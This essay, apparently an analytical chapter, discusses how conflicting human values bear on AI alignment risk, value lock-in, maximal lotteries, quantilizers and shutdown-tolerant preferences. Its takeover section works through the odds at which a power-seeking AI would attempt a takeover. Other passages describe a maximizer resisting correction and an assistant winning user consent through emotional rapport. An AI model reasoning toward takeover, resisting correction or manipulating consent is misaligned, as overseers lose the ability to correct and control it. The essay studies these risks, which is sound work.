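The invented groups disagree equally about everything, but real people agree much more about familiar situations. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Scott Alexander (2018) argues that this agreement is a poor guide to extreme situations. Under almost every moral view, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people formed these views around the same everyday cases. But if people took their views to extremes, a utilitarian might want to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer might want everyone to sing songs of praise forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares moral views to railway lines that share a track across San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the region, so the choice of line matters only after they split.

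If he is right, raters can agree about nearly everything in the training data and still have values that conflict badly in situations they have never considered. The number of states acceptable to everyone would then depend on how far the AI searches. An AI that mostly improves medicine and housing produces states people agree on, whereas one that redesigns society from scratch may soon produce states they disagree about. One person's own values can also conflict in unfamiliar situations, as the cycle of judgements about three imaginary populations showed.

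Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks in *An even deeper atheism* why people who fear slightly wrong values in an AI don't fear them equally in one another. Classical and negative utilitarians often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might leave it empty. If every small difference were fatal, people couldn't safely trust anyone else with such power, or even themselves after reading a book that changed their minds. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would neither kill everyone nor create a worthless future.

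That is a judgement rather than evidence, since nobody has ever had this much power. But anyone who shares it should doubt that small differences in values always lead to disaster. Either the differences between people's values would do less harm than the strongest claims about fragility imply, or those values would become similar enough after reflection to avoid disaster. In the second case, the incoherence between people's values would be partly temporary, and it isn't clear that an AI's values would converge with theirs.

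People trust their friends without being able to write down exactly what those friends value. If an AI were as well aligned with someone as her friends are, but far more intelligent than they are, would it still be safe?

Pessimists argue that friends do little harm partly because they have little power and many of their mistakes cancel out. A friend ten times as intelligent would be better at getting what she wanted, even where she was wrong about what is good. They cite dictators whose well-meant policies ended badly because nothing limited their errors. Optimists doubt that dictators are good examples, since they may not mean well and have to spend much of their effort on staying in power. Optimists also ask whether pessimists would like to make their friends less intelligent, since it would be a strange coincidence if people were already exactly as intelligent as is safe. Some pessimists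 accept that less intelligent people would be safer, because chimpanzees are in no danger of wiping themselves out.

The optimists seem right that a friend's greater intelligence needn't turn small differences in values into disasters, because she would also be better at foreseeing consequences. But besides having similar values, a friend usually cares if she finds that she has misunderstood what someone wants, and changes course. An AI with the same concern might not need exactly the right values. Without it, an AI could share almost all of a person's values and still override that person where they differed. People also judge their friends using a good deal of knowledge about how human minds work, as well as their friends' behaviour, and developers would need comparable knowledge of an AI to be equally confident in it.

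### Catastrophes that don't depend on incoherence

A third position is that incoherence makes little difference to the risk. The people at the railway junction all agree that a crash is the worst outcome. The AI causes one because it has learned this preference incorrectly. The proof would be the same if everyone had perfectly consistent values.

Extinction is the most important example, since people with conflicting values largely agree in opposing it. The question of whose values an AI should have can seem irrelevant if the AI is going to kill everyone. Carlsmith reports that people in Yudkowsky's camp get frustrated by this question and compare it to fighting over a "poisoned banana".

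The shared objection to extinction weakens the higher-risk view, since developers don't have to resolve every conflict between human values to teach an AI that killing everyone is wrong. But agreement removes only one source of error, so the AI may still fail to learn or retain that lesson.

A catastrophic loss of control depends even less on human incoherence. Carlsmith lists the tendency of capable agents to seek power as a separate assumption from the fragility of value, and an AI could indeed seek power even if value isn't fragile. Suppose that an AI values a future run by humans at 99, a future it runs itself at 100, and a failed takeover at 0, and cares about nothing else. It will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success exceeds 99%. So even an AI with values close enough to people's that it would be almost as happy with their choices as with its own could try to take over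 if doing so were easy enough.

Fragile value matters when a takeover is difficult. If the AI values a human-run future at only 20, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 20%. These figures leave out any objection the AI may have to deceiving or overpowering people, and a strong enough objection would stop it in both cases.

People who disagree but have to compromise may never push the future to an extreme that an AI would hate, and they may leave some room for its aims, so it would have less to gain from taking over. But a divided humanity might also be easier to overpower.

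## Whether a settlement would become permanent, and whether it can be left open

People can recover from a bad settlement if they can still replace it. The higher-risk view therefore depends on the claim that an AI's settlement would survive every attempt to revise it. History offers little support for that claim. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies invaded.

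### How an AI could preserve a settlement

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say they think advanced AI could remove the main causes of such collapses. Regimes have fallen because foreigners intervened, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own supporters rebelled. A worldwide institution run by AI systems would have no foreign enemies. The systems would not age, and they would not rebel if developers had given them the right goals.

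Such an institution would first have to remember its values. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the Bible's authors about dilemmas created by new technologies. An AI could learn the views of the institution's founders in great detail and apply them to new cases. Spare copies would protect the AI from damage. If each copy of a piece of information independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, trusting the majority of three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000.

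The institution would also have to keep acting on those values, but AI systems that learn from experience might come to want something else. The institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI and ask for its judgement on difficult cases. It could also have many AI systems with different experiences vote, which would cancel out random changes. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that might change an AI's values, even if that ended philosophy.

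Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This conclusion depends on demanding conditions. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, developers must have learned to give it the goals they intend, and most of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution. The three Forethought researchers claim only that all this is feasible, and they are less sure about keeping an AI's goals stable than about storing information or fending off rivals. They think people could also lose control permanently if developers keep building more capable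 systems without ever learning to control their goals.

Incoherent values would make such an institution harder to run. It would be unclear what those values imply in some new situations, so copies of the AI might disagree about what the founders would have wanted. The institution could avoid this by preventing new situations, and the researchers describe an extreme version that halts technological and social progress for this reason. Incoherence might therefore make a settlement harder to preserve, but more stifling if it were preserved. The incoherent AI that the lower-risk view expects would also be bad at preserving a settlement, because new experiences could change a loose collection of habits and intuitions more easily than a single explicit goal.

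The blog Cold Takes used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. Its post *Weak point in “most important century”* counts lock-in among the weakest points of that argument and calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it shows what people could build and gives little attention to whether they would build it.

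### A loop between models and their users

Values might also become fixed without anyone planning it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn from what people write, influence what people believe, and then learn from those influenced beliefs. They model this loop as one AI and $N-1$ people trying to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a rough measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines all the people's estimates.

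The people make one mistake. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. Let $\lambda_1$ be how much the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as oneself and 0.1 means a tenth as much. Any confidence in the AI's estimate passes to $N-1$ people and comes back two rounds later, multiplied by

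$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this factor is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements correct old errors. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the echo becomes about a million times stronger over twenty rounds. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the factor is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong number, which depends on the errors in its early measurements.

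This result, which looks like an arbitrary settlement becoming permanent, depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. With millions of users, the factor would exceed 1 even if the AI trusted each user only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the factor would equal $\lambda_2$. The loop would then lock errors in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that nobody ever notices the echo.

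It also doesn't need incoherent values, since everyone in it wants an accurate estimate. Conflicting values might make people less likely to converge, because two people who want different things have a reason to disagree even after hearing the same advice. But measurements can't correct values the way they can correct estimates, so if a group did drift together, it might be harder to correct.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to see whether something similar happens with opinions. Each simulated person started with opinions from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether falling populations would benefit future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarized what they all believed. Opinions converged on the topics tested. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth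 Bader Ginsburg, two opposing camps had almost merged after 200 rounds. This isn't very surprising, since the simulated people all ran on the same model and were told to update their beliefs after consulting an apparent expert.

The researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions trained on newer human data, and it stayed lower. In some cases, though, the range grew over time, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users, and people who write to a chatbot about fewer things don't necessarily hold fewer values. The data are reason to keep watching for such a loop, but they fall far short of showing that anyone's values have become impossible to change.

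### When conflicts can no longer wait

Societies often live with contradictory aims because they don't have to resolve them at once. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives three reasons for this: the effects of decisions arrive slowly, institutions take time to act, and economic, social and political life are partly separate. A country can pursue both economic growth and a clean environment for decades, with the contradiction causing only local damage that people can partly repair.

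The three researchers expect advanced AI to remove this slack by speeding up decisions and tying parts of society more closely together. A contradiction that used to cause slow, local damage could then cause a sudden crisis everywhere. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other within milliseconds caused extreme swings in share prices, and a 1983 false alarm from an automated Soviet warning system that brought the world close to nuclear war.

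Here incoherence contributes to the harm itself. If people's aims were compatible, faster decisions would mostly bring them what they wanted sooner.

The argument is about instability, though, which is almost the opposite of lock-in. The flash crash was brief, and the false alarm did not lead to war. A crisis would become a catastrophe only if it had an irreversible outcome, such as extinction or one group's permanent victory. Sornette and colleagues believe the changes would often be irreversible, but they rely on historical comparisons and don't measure how often.

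They also consider whether AI might make societies more stable by giving many people similar abilities. They accept this could happen where everyone competes at a fixed task, but in politics and business they expect AI to make new kinds of action possible. They think a few well-organized groups would exploit these first, as has happened before.

One proposed remedy is to keep some of the friction on purpose. Governments could require a delay and several approvals before an AI takes a large or irreversible action, and could keep failures in one system from spreading to others. Finance, aviation and nuclear command already use such delays despite strong pressure to act fast. The delays would give people time to object, but they help only if competitors can't gain an advantage by avoiding them.

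### What works against permanence

Rivalry between developers is an obstacle to lock-in. If several companies or governments control AI systems of similar strength, no single settlement governs everyone. In the stress test of model specifications, models from different companies often settled the same conflict differently, so rivalry does offer some variety. That variety may not last, because one rival may win and because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew.

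The rivals may instead make a deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with conflicting values could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise. Without such an AI, each side has to worry that the other will break its promises once it becomes stronger. An AI that both sides had inspected and that was powerful enough to enforce the agreement could remove that worry, but it would also make the compromise very hard to change.

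Developers also replace their models often, and a retired model can't keep imposing its settlement. But a new model may learn from text and ratings that its predecessors influenced. *The Specification Trap* adds that each round of retraining only replaces one fixed target with another, so the model still can't revise its values between updates. That is a fair criticism of the idea that retraining solves the problem of conflicting values, but a weak reason to expect lock-in, because people who can change the target every few months have many chances to notice a mistake. The paper accepts that frequent updates can keep the mismatch tolerable, and expects serious danger when an AI can exploit the mismatch faster than developers can correct it.

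Disagreement between people may be the most important obstacle to a permanent settlement. Forethought's researchers think that getting powerful groups to agree would be much harder than paying for a stable institution. They also concede that almost nobody might want to build one whose goals its founders couldn't change later. People who know that their own values are unsettled have another reason to refuse, so incoherence, if people recognize it, could lower the risk of a permanent settlement.

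Disagreement can also make a permanent settlement more likely, because a group that expects its opponents to make their values permanent has a reason to act first. If AI made wars and changes of power much more frequent, leaders might also seek stability simply to survive. Without first agreeing on a complete set of values, they could adopt an arrangement meant to last a few decades and make it a little harder to change each time they renewed it.

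### Lotteries instead of winners

If people can't be sure of revising a settlement later, they can try to avoid making one. Nash learning from human feedback does this by training a model against an opponent. Each of the two tries to give answers that people prefer to the other's, and training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from model $\pi$ to one from its opponent $\pi'$. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, if people who are indifferent choose at random, the solution is a maximal lottery. This is a voting rule that may return a set of probabilities instead of a single winner.

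In the earlier example, three equal groups of raters disagree about how a chatbot should tell a patient how long she has to live. If the chatbot always gives a frank estimate, an opponent that always refers her to a doctor wins two thirds of the comparisons. Every other fixed answer has the same weakness. But a chatbot that gives each of the three answers a third of the time can't lose on average. Against an opponent that always refers, its frank answers win a third of the time, its comforting answers two thirds, and its own referrals half, for an average of one half.

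The probabilities change if the groups differ in size. Let $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ be the shares of the population whose first choices are frankness, comfort and a referral. According to Pásztor and colleagues, as long as each share is below a half, the solution is

$$\text{frank: } 1-2g_3 \qquad \text{comfort: } 1-2g_1 \qquad \text{referral: } 1-2g_2$$

For an invented population, this gives:

| Answer | People who rank it first | How often the chatbot gives it |
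|---|---|---|
| Frank | 45% | 60% |
| Comfort | 35% | 10% |
| Referral | 20% | 30% |

Comfort is the second most popular first choice, but the chatbot hardly ever offers it, so a maximal lottery does not give each group its share. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery picks that answer every time. When 60% of people want a referral and 40% want frankness, the chatbot always offers a referral. The method leaves a question open when majority preferences form a cycle, but it settles ordinary disagreements in the majority's favour.

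It does remove some of the accidents of RLHF. The solution doesn't depend on how often raters compared each pair, as long as developers can estimate every pairwise preference accurately. It also never gives the rambling version of the frank answer, because everyone who compares the two prefers the clear one.

Choosing answers by lottery makes them inconsistent, since two patients who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. Pásztor and colleagues note that this can be undesirable where people need a decisive answer. In their method, one policy gives a first answer and another learns to offer something that people would prefer to it. With three equal groups, a user has a 67% chance of seeing her favourite answer within two attempts, compared with 56% for repeated draws from the lottery. She is certain to see it within three attempts, compared with a 70% chance under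 the lottery. This lets each user settle the conflict for herself without settling it for the next user.

Both methods work best when there will be another attempt. A lottery repeated over a thousand conversations spreads the losses between groups, but a lottery over whether to abolish private property everywhere happens only once, and the losing side gets no comfort from having had a fair chance.

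### Stopping short of the best score

Another way to soften a settlement is to limit how hard the AI optimizes it. A maximizer takes the action with the highest score, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction of actions. Suppose an AI is considering 1,000 plans whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one terrible plan has mistakenly received the top score:

| The AI chooses from | Chance of the terrible plan | Average score |
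|---|---|---|
| The best plan only | 100% | 1.00 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 0.995 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 0.95 |
| All plans | 0.1% | 0.50 |

The AI gives up 5% of the score to avoid the terrible plan 99 times out of 100. A quantilizer is also less sensitive to tiny differences in score. If plans that favour liberty and plans that favour equality are both in the top 10%, the AI may choose either, even if an accident of the data has scored one kind slightly higher.

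However, 1% is still a large chance of something irreversible. An AI that made a hundred such choices independently would have a 63% chance of carrying out a terrible plan at least once. The protection also depends on terrible plans being rare. If fifty of the thousand were terrible and all of them scored near the top, the chance for a single choice would be 50%. Cross and colleagues suggest that quantilizers could be easier to redirect once people discover a mistake, whereas a maximizer might try to prevent the correction. They offer this as a direction for research and haven't proved it.

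The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed leaving gaps in an AI's preferences so that people can still correct it. The AI would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. It might prefer finishing five reports to finishing four before a shutdown on Friday, yet have no preference between four reports by Friday and ten by Sunday. It would still have no preference if the ten reports became eleven. The AI would therefore have no reason to make sacrifices to delay its shutdown.

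Thornley uses gaps differently from Eckersley, who proposes leaving disputed moral questions unranked. Thornley's AI could still settle the conflict between liberty and equality badly, but people would be able to switch it off. It is difficult to train an AI that really has such preferences and keeps them as it becomes more capable. Wentworth's argument that systems have an incentive to close their gaps is also a reason to doubt that the AI would keep them, although the argument depends on how the AI makes decisions.

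Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they were better informed, but only where those wishes agree, and would hold back where they conflict. That would keep the AI from imposing one side's ideal on the other, but holding back can also decide a dispute. If people disagree about whether parents may alter their children's genes, an AI that stays out lets some parents go ahead, and their descendants inherit the changes.

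### The moment of action

*The Specification Trap* raises an objection that applies to all these devices. An AI can represent several conflicting values without ranking them, and it can rule out any option that is worse than another in every respect. But several options will usually remain, and it can carry out only one. It must then weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. A content moderation system may be designed to respect both free expression and users' safety, but it still has to either remove a post or leave it up.

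Each device does at least one of these things. A maximal lottery turns people's preferences into odds and picks an option at random using them. A quantilizer chooses partly by chance, but relies on a score that already weighs the values. Thornley's AI must still do something when it has no preference. Coherent extrapolated volition leaves the matter to people. *The Specification Trap* argues that asking people about every decision would be far too slow, and that their answers would show what they choose rather than what they ought to choose.

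The objection is right that no system can act and leave everything undecided. But a choice about one post or one patient needn't decide the next. A settlement is dangerous when it governs many important cases and people can't change it, and a device can reduce that danger even if each choice it makes is partly arbitrary. This is close to the paper's diagnosis, in which the trap occurs at the point where a set of values stops changing in response to what it governs.

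That suggests treating reversible and irreversible choices differently. An AI could settle small conflicts by lottery or by a rough weighting, and ask people before doing anything they couldn't undo. Asking would burden people much less if such choices were rare. The delays that Sornette and colleagues recommend would give people time to consider them.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the AI can influence the people who give it. In one of the paper's examples, developers train an assistant to obtain users' consent before taking important actions. Over time it builds an emotional rapport with the users, and they agree to things they would once have refused. Their consent no longer protects them, even though the assistant has followed its instructions.

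Keeping everything open is also risky, because values that people can always revise can get worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People with conflicting values could support this more easily than a permanent answer to their conflicts, although they would still have to agree on who gets a vote and what counts as reflection.

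### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants the models to emphasize cooperation, compromise and terms acceptable to people with very different views where ethical traditions disagree. It also wants them to give high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. A model working by itself should be especially careful before destructive actions, since that is when waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic says that giving AI systems power people couldn't take back would require extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now.

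OpenAI's published specification resolves many conflicts by rank, putting the company's own rules before a developer's instructions and a developer's instructions before a user's. This ranking doesn't determine how a model should weigh honesty against kindness when nobody has given an instruction about either.

A preference for compromise is itself a settlement, and people who regard a practice as murder may not accept a compromise about it. But this preference leaves more room for the losing side than most settlements do, and Anthropic can revise it. Models may not follow it, though. They must also recognize when a choice is irreversible, which is hardest when the change comes in many small steps, each of which people could have undone.
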